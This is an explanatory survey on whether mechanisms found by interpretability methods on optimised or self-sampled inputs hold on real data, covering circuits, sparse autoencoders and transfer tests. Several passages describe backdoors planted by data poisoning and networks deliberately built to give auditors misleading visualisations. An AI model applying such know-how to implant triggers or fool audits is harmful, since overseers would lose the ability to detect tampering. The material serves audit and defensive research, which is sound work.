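# Whether mechanisms found on a network's self-generated inputs hold on real data

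## Background: studying a network without its training data

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. During training, a program adjusts the constants in these steps, called weights, over a very large number of examples until the outputs fit. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out from the finished network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its inner workings to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

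Most of this work consists of running a network on examples and recording what happens inside. The obvious choice is real data, meaning inputs from the distribution that developers trained the network on or that people later use it on. Researchers often have no training data, and sometimes no record of use either, but they can use the network itself to synthesise inputs. For example, they can run an image classifier in reverse to produce pictures that strongly activate a chosen part of it, or sample text from a language model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the mechanisms found on these inputs also operate on ordinary photographs and prose.

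### What researchers look for inside a network

An *activation* is a number that the network computes on the way from input to output. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. Each activation is computed by a *unit*, or neuron. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses the image classifier CaffeNet as its running example. CaffeNet's last layer has a unit for the class "bell pepper", trained to activate more strongly on pictures of bell peppers, but the units in earlier layers have no labels.

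A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. It usually corresponds to a direction in the network's activations rather than to a single unit. A direction is a fixed pattern across many units that can be present to varying degrees. For example, in a hypothetical layer of two units, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might represent "this text is in French". A French sentence with activations (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on that feature. A sentence with activations (4, −3) would score 0 even though the first unit is more active on it, so that unit's activation alone doesn't show whether a text is in French. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks can also represent more features than they have units, provided that few of the features are present at any one time.

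Researchers try to separate such overlapping directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each position in $z$ corresponds to one *latent*, an entry in the dictionary, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds its direction. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero, either through a penalty or by keeping only the few largest values. On a French rental contract, ideally only a few latents would be active, including one for French and one for legal prose. A latent in the dictionary may not match a feature of the network.

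A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when the rest is removed or replaced. To find one, researchers commonly use activation patching, which Sharkey and colleagues illustrate with two prompts. While the network completes "the capital of France is", the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value it had on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that makes the two answers differ. Repeating this across the network identifies a set of components that matter for the task. *Circuit faithfulness* measures how closely that set, run alone, reproduces the whole network's output on stated inputs. The result depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. For example, this pair of prompts cannot show how the network determines that the answer should be a city,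 because both prompts require one.

A *mechanism* is the set of features and connections that produce a given behaviour. Most mechanisms arise as a by-product of training, but a *backdoor* is one that an attacker put there. Attackers commonly do this by *poisoning* the training data, which means adding doctored examples to it. In an early demonstration, a small visual mark made a traffic-sign classifier mislabel a stop sign, though the classifier did well on ordinary test images. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example in text. Someone fine-tunes (further trains) a language model to name the right capital of a country even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. When a user suggests that the capital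 of Peru is Quito, the finished model answers Lima, unless the question opens with that phrase, in which case it answers Quito.

"Quartz ledger:" is the *implanted trigger*. An analyst who studies the finished model may find a pattern that produces the same output, called a *recovered trigger*. It need not be the same phrase. The usual measure of either trigger's effectiveness is its *attack success rate*, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output.

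### Why the methods need inputs

A network has activations only while it is processing an input. To guess what a unit responds to, researchers typically collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. To fit a sparse autoencoder, they record activations over a large body of text, and the resulting latents depend on which text they use. Sharkey and colleagues regard this dependence as undesirable in a method that people hoped would find a network's basic units of computation. Patching requires at least two prompts.

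Weight analysis, used in backdoor detection, is an exception because it looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the network. Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model and ranks the tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) by how strongly the difference acts on each. This produces a candidate token, but Khilar describes the statistic as locating a correlate of the trigger, not the mechanism. Explaining how the trigger takes effect still requires inputs.

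### Why the training data may be missing

Developers often do not disclose their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on five points about their data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether outsiders could access it and whether they could reconstruct it. Eight of the 13 met none of the five. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models, but of the five points they disclosed only the size. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright suits against several developers give companies a reason not to disclose more.

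Privacy can have the same effect. A hospital that shares a network for predicting patients' risk may not be allowed to share the medical records used to train it. Deleting data is more final than withholding it. According to the timeline in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 & 2 datasets* (2025), a post about authors' lawsuits against OpenAI, the company stopped using two book collections in late 2021, after training GPT-3 on them, and deleted both in 2022. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data from the pirate library LibGen. Such messages can't replace the deleted data as inputs to a network.

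Poisoning creates a different difficulty, since an analyst may have what looks like the complete training set but lack the examples an attacker added. More often, the analyst has no training data. For this reason, TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme on hidden backdoors, concentrated on inspecting finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that many organisations take their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the data used to train them.

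*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to select public web text that can stand in for a fine-tuned model's undisclosed training data. Such text has the advantage of being written by people, but it may include material unlike anything the model learned from. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspect that a sparse autoencoder trained on unsuitable text will learn patterns that misrepresent the model, so they have the model write the text instead.

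Inventing inputs by hand works for some networks. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) concerns audits of clinical prediction networks, where the task is to find groups of patients whose predicted risk differs from what their other characteristics imply. Those networks are small enough that one of the baselines is an exhaustive search by script. No such search is possible for images or text. A colour image at CaffeNet's input size, 227 pixels square, consists of 154,587 numbers. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows nearly six billion billion sequences of four tokens, the length of "Quartz ledger:". Something has to guide the choice of inputs, and the network can be used to do this in two different ways.

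### Optimised inputs and sampled inputs

Training adjusts the weights and leaves the examples alone. To run an image classifier in reverse, the analyst freezes the weights and adjusts the image. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$. The goal is an image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[\,a(x) - R(x)\,]$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The analyst starts from random noise, calculates for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the quantity in brackets, and moves all the pixels a small step in the helpful direction:

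$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_t}\,[\,a(x_t) - R(x_t)\,]$$

This is gradient ascent with step size $\epsilon$. It stops when the activation passes some threshold or the number of steps reaches the analyst's limit. Nguyen and colleagues say one advantage of the method is that it needs no access to the training set, given a strong enough assumption about what images look like.

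An *optimised input* is any input found by adjusting pixels or tokens until a chosen unit or output responds strongly. Searches for backdoor triggers also use this method, but the goal is a pattern that causes one particular output on many different inputs. The search is harder with text because tokens are discrete and can't be changed in small steps.

A language model, on the other hand, can produce text without any search. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these, as *Sampling via Decision-Flow* (2026) sets out:

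$$p(y_0, \ldots, y_T) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_0, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Repeatedly drawing a token and appending it to the text so far produces a complete text sampled from the model's own distribution. Cho and colleagues supply only the beginning-of-sequence token and let the model continue from there. Text that a model generates this way, with no prompt or a minimal one, is *self-sampled text*.

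The text a model generates depends on the rule for choosing each token. If four possible next tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, plain sampling picks the least probable one time in twenty. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces the same text every time it starts from the start token alone. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so with p = 0.9 it never picks the least probable of the four. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that generated text is also exceptionally easy for the model to predict, because the same probabilities that measure how predictable a token is were used to select it.

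Optimised images and self-sampled text are likely to differ from real data in different ways, and neither necessarily resembles what users send. An optimised image is extreme by construction, and the search ignores how often similar images occur, except as far as the penalty accounts for it. Self-sampled text is typical of what the model produces. Cho and colleagues treat a pre-trained model as a proxy for its training distribution, which is reasonable to the extent that the model has learned that distribution and the sampling rule has not excluded its rare parts.

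### From synthesised inputs to real ones

Features and connections that produce a behaviour on synthesised inputs may not produce it on real ones. The inference from one to the other has some plausibility because the weights are the same in both cases, but which parts of a network contribute to its output also depends on the input. Two inputs can lead to the same output through different components, and a component that dominates on an optimised image might be almost inactive on a photograph.

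For an auditor, this can decide what happens to a model. In July 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash as part of an investigation into the security implications of American companies building AI models into their business. They acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese open-weight models because they are low-cost and easy to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Suppose a company has downloaded such a model to answer customers and asks an auditor to check it for backdoors. The auditor gets the weights but no training data, and after a long search finds a string of tokens that makes the model approve any refund.

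The string may be the phrase an attacker implanted, or similar enough to set off the same mechanism. It may also exploit a weakness that the model learned from innocent data, which Reese and colleagues call a natural Trojan. If the auditor mistakes such a weakness for an implanted trigger, the company may discard a model that nobody tampered with. If there is also a backdoor, the company may block the string and leave the attacker's phrase working. The auditor could compare what the model does on the recovered string with what it does on the attacker's phrase, but the examples containing that phrase are in the training data, which the auditor doesn't have.

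## What it means for a mechanism to hold on real data

Since circuit faithfulness depends on the inputs, an exact definition has to name them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, give one that does. They start from a task, which consists of a dataset $D$ of inputs $x$ with answers $y$, and a rule $s$ for scoring an output. In one of the versions they give, the error of a circuit $C$ as a stand-in for the whole network $M$ is the expected gap between their scores:

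$$F_D(C) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big|\,s(M(x),y) - s(C(x),y)\,\big|$$

A circuit's faithfulness can be measured by the gap between its score on a task and the whole model's score. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. In one task, a language model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The score is the probability assigned to endings above 32, minus the probability assigned to other endings. If the whole model scores 0.8 on this sentence and the circuit scores 0.7, the gap is 0.1.

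Since the error is averaged over $D$, a circuit's error on synthesised inputs can be very different from its error on real data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar gap when they trained small language models to close nested brackets and then simplified part of each model's attention layer. When they reduced that part to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right.

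The choice of inputs also affects how a circuit runs. The analyst has to replace the signals that the circuit would normally receive from the removed parts of the network, using substitutes such as zeros, activations from another prompt, or averages over many prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out that an average removes only the information that varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they have in common, such as the need for a city in the prompts about France and Italy. They found that the scores of published circuits change a great deal with such choices, so a comparison between synthesised and real inputs should use the same substitutes for both.

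Comparing averages can also hide failures. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. In the full model, the right name scored on average 3.56 logits higher than the other name (logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and the circuit's average was within 0.46 of that. But errors in opposite directions cancel when only the averages are compared. A circuit that overshot by 2 on half the prompts and undershot by 2 on the rest would match the model's average exactly, whereas the formula above would give it an error of 2.

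uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which this circuit does worst. They measured the KL divergence between the outputs of model and circuit, which is zero when two probability distributions match. Its mean was 5.15 and its maximum 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant until something romantic comes up. Their test was harsher than the original one, because the substitute activations came from prompts with different objects and places as well as different names.

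Synthesised inputs raise a further difficulty because an optimised image has no correct label. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's answer with the model's answer instead of the correct one, and reports agreement separately for prompts the model gets wrong. This comparison needs no correct label, so it can be made on any input.

A mechanism found on synthesised inputs *holds* on real data if it meets two conditions. Its components must be active on the real inputs that show the behaviour. When run alone, it must also reproduce the network's output on those inputs about as closely as a mechanism of the same size fitted to real data. Both conditions are limited to inputs that show the behaviour because many units are inactive most of the time. If a unit responds to one photograph in a hundred, a circuit that always outputs zero matches it exactly on the other 99.

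### A unit worked by hand

A unit with three inputs, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show how the two errors come apart:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \text{ReLU}(3x_3 - 2)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the term in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is above zero only when their sum is above 1, and the term in $x_3$ is above zero only when $x_3$ is above two thirds.

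An analyst without data searches for the input that maximises $h$, limiting the total $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ to at most 1, much as image searches penalise unnatural pictures. Under this limit $x_1 + x_2$ can never exceed 1, so the term in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is always zero. The search therefore returns (0, 0, 1), where $h = 3 - 2 = 1$, and the analyst concludes that the unit detects $x_3$.

Suppose that in real data $x_3$ never exceeds 0.5. Then $3x_3 - 2$ is at most −0.5, so the $x_3$ term is zero on every real input. In practice, the unit responds to $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. On the real input (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), for instance, $h$ is 0.7. The search could not have found this input because its total is 2.0, twice the budget.

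Each term can be treated as a candidate circuit by replacing the other with zero. Take (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.5) as the real data. The unit's outputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which gives these errors:

| Circuit | Error on the optimised input | Average error on the real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Term in $x_3$, found by optimisation | 0 | 0.33 |
| Term in $x_1$ and $x_2$, found on real data | 1 | 0 |

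Dropping the budget only partly helps. The maximiser becomes (1, 1, 1), where $h = 2$ and each term contributes 1, so half of the response still never occurs on real data. To get the right answer, the analyst would have to restrict the search to $x_3$ below 0.5, and that bound is a fact about the missing data.

A perfect score on one optimised input is weak evidence that a mechanism holds on real data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can agree with the full model on a single sample and still compute a very different function everywhere else.

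### Four possible outcomes

When an analyst checks mechanisms found on synthesised inputs against real data, there are four possible outcomes. A mechanism may hold. It may exist only on synthesised inputs, like the $x_3$ term. A real mechanism, like the term in $x_1$ and $x_2$, may never appear on the synthesised inputs. Or the circuit found on real data may look different from the one found on synthesised inputs but do the same job.

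*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural data but becomes active and influences behaviour under an intervention such as activation patching. In the paper's worked example, a small network separates class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to an activation vector from class B changes the output to A, as intended. But in one of the example's two cases, the change comes entirely from a unit that is zero on every natural example of either class.

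*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) explains how a trained network could contain pathways that appear dormant. Two directions in its activations may have effects that normally cancel, so the component containing them seems to have no effect. Changing the activations along only one of the two directions stops the effects from cancelling.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has a threshold slightly above the highest value that any of their test prompts produces, much as the $x_3$ term needs two thirds and real data reaches at most a half, so the planted units didn't change the models' behaviour on those prompts.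 They then ran an optimiser that searches for a direction in the activations that switches the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". With the more visible kinds of planted pathway, between 81% and 100% of the directions that switched the answer on this task got most of their effect from the planted units.

The results were more reassuring in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their natural range. Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen barred the optimiser from the directions that carry the genuine signal, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task at the last token depended on such activity. They call these cases candidates because an unmodified model offers no ground truth. Overwriting activations is also more drastic than changing an input, because it can put a network into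 a state that no input would produce. The percentages therefore can't be used as estimates for optimised images or text, but they do show that an optimiser will use a silent pathway if it can reach one.

Liu and Chen also tested whether distance from natural activations could identify the successful interventions that depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance. These interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others. A synthesised input may therefore be no more trustworthy for looking realistic.

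An analysis of synthesised inputs will miss a real mechanism if none of those inputs activate it. For example, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that certain components respond to romantic objects. A thousand sampled sentences about shops and drinks would not activate those components, and an analyst working from those sentences would have no sign that anything was missing.

Two circuits can do the same job without sharing any components. *Interpretability in the Wild* illustrates this with a hypothetical network that has two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One analysis may find the first circuit and another the second, and both circuits would be perfectly faithful. In real language models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits for copying common tokens and circuits for copying rare ones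 differed in structure, but each could do the other's job.

### The transfer test

A transfer test separates these outcomes. The analyst fits one circuit on synthesised inputs and another on real data, and scores both circuits on new inputs of both kinds, which makes four scores. Two of them are controls. If a circuit does badly on new inputs of the kind that produced it, the method has failed and the other scores mean little. The informative scores are the two where the inputs change:

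| Circuit from synthesised inputs, scored on real data | Circuit from real data, scored on synthesised inputs | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Low error | The mechanism holds, or a different-looking circuit does the same job |
| Low error | High error | Synthesised inputs use what real data uses, and something else as well |
| High error | Low error | Synthesised inputs miss part of the real mechanism |
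| High error | High error | Each kind of input uses something that the other does not |

The toy unit with the budget belongs in the bottom row. Without the budget, the optimised input (1, 1, 1) leads the analyst to keep both terms. The resulting circuit makes no errors on real data, where the $x_3$ term is inactive, but the circuit found on real data outputs 1 instead of 2 on the optimised input, so this case belongs in the low–high row. An analyst who ran only the test on real data would report a success and describe the unit as a detector of all three inputs.

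The design has a precedent in work on artificial data. To judge whether generated records were realistic, *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017) trained a model on them and tested it on real records, then trained on real records and tested on generated ones. Koochali, Walch and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain*, used 80 datasets to check what each direction can detect. When they deleted all but one class from the stand-in for generated data, testing a classifier trained on real data did not reveal the loss, because the remaining examples were still easy to classify. Training on the depleted data and testing on real data revealed it in every dataset. That direction can miss unrealistic examples, however, because a classifier can do well on real data even if some of its training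 examples resemble nothing real.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this kind of test on circuits, using pairs of prompt sets they had written as variants of one task. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. They interpret one-way transfer as a sign that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap, and failure in both directions as the best evidence of different mechanisms. They gave every circuit the same size, 5% of the model's connections. Equal size matters because a larger circuit has more room for parts that happen to be useful elsewhere, and a circuit made of the whole network would transfer perfectly.

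Their results also give a reason not to pool the inputs. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit fitted to an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and it consisted almost entirely of parts from the two separate circuits. Likewise, if an analyst fitted a circuit to a mixture of synthesised and real inputs, high scores on both could hide the fact that the circuit combines two mechanisms.

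### Why the test needs a baseline

Suppose the circuit found on synthesised inputs has an error of 0.12 on real data, and the circuit found on real data has an error of 0.09. The difference may be due to the synthesised inputs or to chance. The analyst can check by fitting more circuits, each on a fresh sample of real data. If one of them has an error of 0.13, the synthesised inputs did no worse than real data sometimes does. If their errors all stay between 0.08 and 0.10, chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

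Comparisons of structure need this baseline even more. Bayat Makou and colleagues got different circuits when they repeated the extraction on tokens of the same frequency, and sparse autoencoders learn partly different dictionaries when only the random seed changes. A finding that circuits from synthesised and real inputs share half their connections is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many connections two circuits from real data share. Overlap is also a poor guide to function. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

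Rai and colleagues estimated chance variation in their scores by resampling the test prompts. This captures variation from the choice of prompts but not from the fitting, so two full fits on the same kind of data are the safer baseline.

A test must also be able to detect a difference when one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small networks on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from memory, and confirming that the rules relied on different components. Their procedure detected the difference, which makes its failure to find one between common and rare tokens more convincing. For image classifiers, another check compares how similarly a network processes optimised and natural images at each layer, without requiring circuits.

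### Which real data?

So far, "real data" has meant whatever the network normally encounters. When a network has a backdoor, its training data and the data it sees in use can differ in whether they contain the trigger, and so can two parts of the same training set.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues implanted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. For the patch triggers, they added a small picture to one in every 3,000 training images. A smiley-face patch then made the classifier label 95.8% of images as a bullfrog. Together, the 12 backdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points, and testing on those images would not reveal the smiley face's effect. A circuit could therefore leave out the components that produce this effect and still be perfectly faithful to the classifier on every clean image.

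The toy unit shows how much the choice of data affects whether a mechanism appears to hold. Suppose an attacker created the $x_3$ term by adding the input (0, 0, 1) to the training set once in every 3,000 examples. A circuit that omits this term has an average error of 0 on clean data, 1/3,000 (about 0.0003) on the full training set, and 1 on inputs that carry the trigger. Most analysts would treat the training-set error as zero. Data collected during use won't reveal the error either until the attacker starts using the trigger. An analyst therefore needs to score triggered inputs separately before saying that a backdoor mechanism holds.

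The best argument for synthesised inputs is that they can expose behaviour that the available data doesn't trigger. Casper and colleagues point out that a tool that works from a dataset can't discover a backdoor unless the dataset already contains the trigger. A search that builds its inputs from scratch can go outside the range of that data. Going outside that range also led the analyst of the toy unit to the $x_3$ term. That was a discovery if an attacker implanted the term but a mistake if the term is an accident of training, and the scores on clean data are the same either way.

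Some backdoors show up on ordinary data. Casper and colleagues also relabelled photographs that happened to contain a fork, so that the classifier learned to call them cicadas. Many unaltered photographs contain forks, so an analyst might notice the pattern there, although this trigger worked only 30.8% of the time. Casper and colleagues note that a machine-made pattern may influence the network through what a person sees in it or through some hidden motif, so a search that returns a recognisable fork doesn't establish that the network is responding to the fork. Researchers who implant a backdoor can investigate this, because they have the triggered inputs and can use them as the real data in a transfer test.

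## Images optimised to excite a unit

The real data for an ordinary image classifier is photographs. Nobody has planted mechanisms in the network, so there are no triggered inputs to check them against. *Feature visualisation*, which dates from 2009, means optimising images to find out what a unit in such a network responds to. Much of the research on it uses Inception-V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

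### Making a legible image

The analyst first chooses what to maximise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list several options in *Feature Visualization*. One is a single unit at one position in the image. Another is a *channel*, a set of units that apply the same weights at every position, so the pattern can appear anywhere. For a class such as "feather", the analyst can maximise either the class's logit or the probability that the network computes from all the logits. Maximising logits gave them better-looking images. The usual explanation is that a search can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits, but they think probabilities may instead be harder to optimise.

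Gradient ascent starts from random noise and changes the image to increase the unit's response, with a penalty on unnatural images. Without the penalty, it produces fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to make mistakes. Every practical method therefore adds a *prior*, an assumption about what images look like.

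The simplest priors penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step. This removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. A third is to search only among images that a second network, trained on real photographs, can generate. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it's hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

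The search can also adjust the strength of coarse and fine wave patterns across the whole image instead of adjusting individual pixels. The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* does this for 2,560 steps. At each step it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The recipe also uses the correlations between colours in the training set. An analyst without that training set would have to estimate these correlations from other photographs.

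### Causes and correlates

Instead of optimising an image, an analyst who has photographs could look at the ones that activate the unit most, but photographs contain many things at once. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in Inception-V1 for which many of the top photographs show clocks. From those photographs alone, an analyst might conclude that the unit detects clocks, when it detects curves. An optimised image starts from noise, and the search adds only what raises the activation, so numerals and hands should appear only if they help. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's main argument for optimisation is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies those causes.

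The argument is sound for the optimised image, but it doesn't establish that the same pattern causes the unit's response to photographs. In the toy unit, for example, $x_3$ had no effect on real data. Priors complicate the argument further, because a generator trained only on clock faces with numerals will tend to draw the numerals. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a trade-off in which weak priors avoid misleading correlations but produce images that have less to do with real use, and strong priors do the opposite.

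A single optimised image can also make a unit seem more specific than it is. For one unit, optimisation produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images together and added a term that rewards differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed that it responds to this texture, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

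### Comparing optimised images with photographs layer by layer

If an optimised image of a cat reveals how a network recognises cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on Inception-V1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They picked ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each by maximising the activation of the class's unit in the last layer, where it's clear what each unit should respond to.

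For each layer, they compared the activations that two images produce, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Since even unrelated photographs have something in common, they rescaled the correlation:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

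Here $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ that between photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer an optimised cat and a cat photograph correlate at 0.21, two cat photographs at 0.30, and photographs of a cat and an aeroplane at 0.20. The score is (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1, so in that layer the optimised cat is hardly more similar to a real cat than an aeroplane is.

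The scores were close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

An ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain the low scores. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines on two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers do noticeably worse on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, optimised images may be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

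The check roughly measures whether a mechanism's components are active on real inputs, which is the first condition for the mechanism to hold. It compares activations at every position in the image, so an optimised image covered in whiskers might score badly even if it activates the same channels as a photograph of one cat. Similar activations also don't guarantee that the same components produce the answer, because a component can be active without affecting the output.

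A high score also doesn't guarantee that the analyst has understood the unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. An optimised image of a cow on grass would pass the check even if the unit responds only to the grass. They recommend using optimised images to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. Their results come from last-layer units in one network, so they may not apply to units in earlier layers.

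### Networks built to produce misleading images

An optimised image can also have nothing to do with a unit's response to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by adding what they call a fooling circuit to Inception-V1. It starts with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small separate classifier, $E$, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for optimised images, including the unfinished images that a search passes through. Three more units combine these outputs:

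$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. Suppose $k = 100$ and a photograph of a feather gives $F = 12$ and $D = 1$. Since $E = 1$, $B$ is zero and $C$ is 12, so $A$ is 12, the same as the feather unit. During a search $E$ is 0, so $B$ equals $D$ and $C$ is zero. Maximising $A$ therefore maximises $D$ and produces a picture of doughnuts, even though $A$ responds to feathers in every photograph.

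Geirhos and colleagues built one of these circuits for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's optimised image was that of a different class. Accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. The small loss came from errors by $E$, which was right on 99.49% of held-out images. In another version, they replaced $D$ with a unit whose weights formed a copy of the Mona Lisa.

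Their second method needs no separate classifier. Optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs, so they added units with thresholds that no photograph reached to a layer of another network, ResNet-50. Optimising an image for any of the 512 units in that layer then produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Someone has to build these networks deliberately, and an analyst who suspects a particular trick can probably get around it. For example, stopping the search at activations typical of photographs might avoid the added thresholds. The demonstrations matter most for audits, where a developer may have something to hide. They don't measure how often ordinary training produces units with such misleading optimised images.

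### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Both tricks work because a function's highest point does little to determine its other values. For example, suppose two units each take a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, and one outputs $x$ while the other outputs $x^{50}$. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so a perfect search would return the same input for both. But at $x = 0.9$ the first outputs 0.9 and the second about 0.005.

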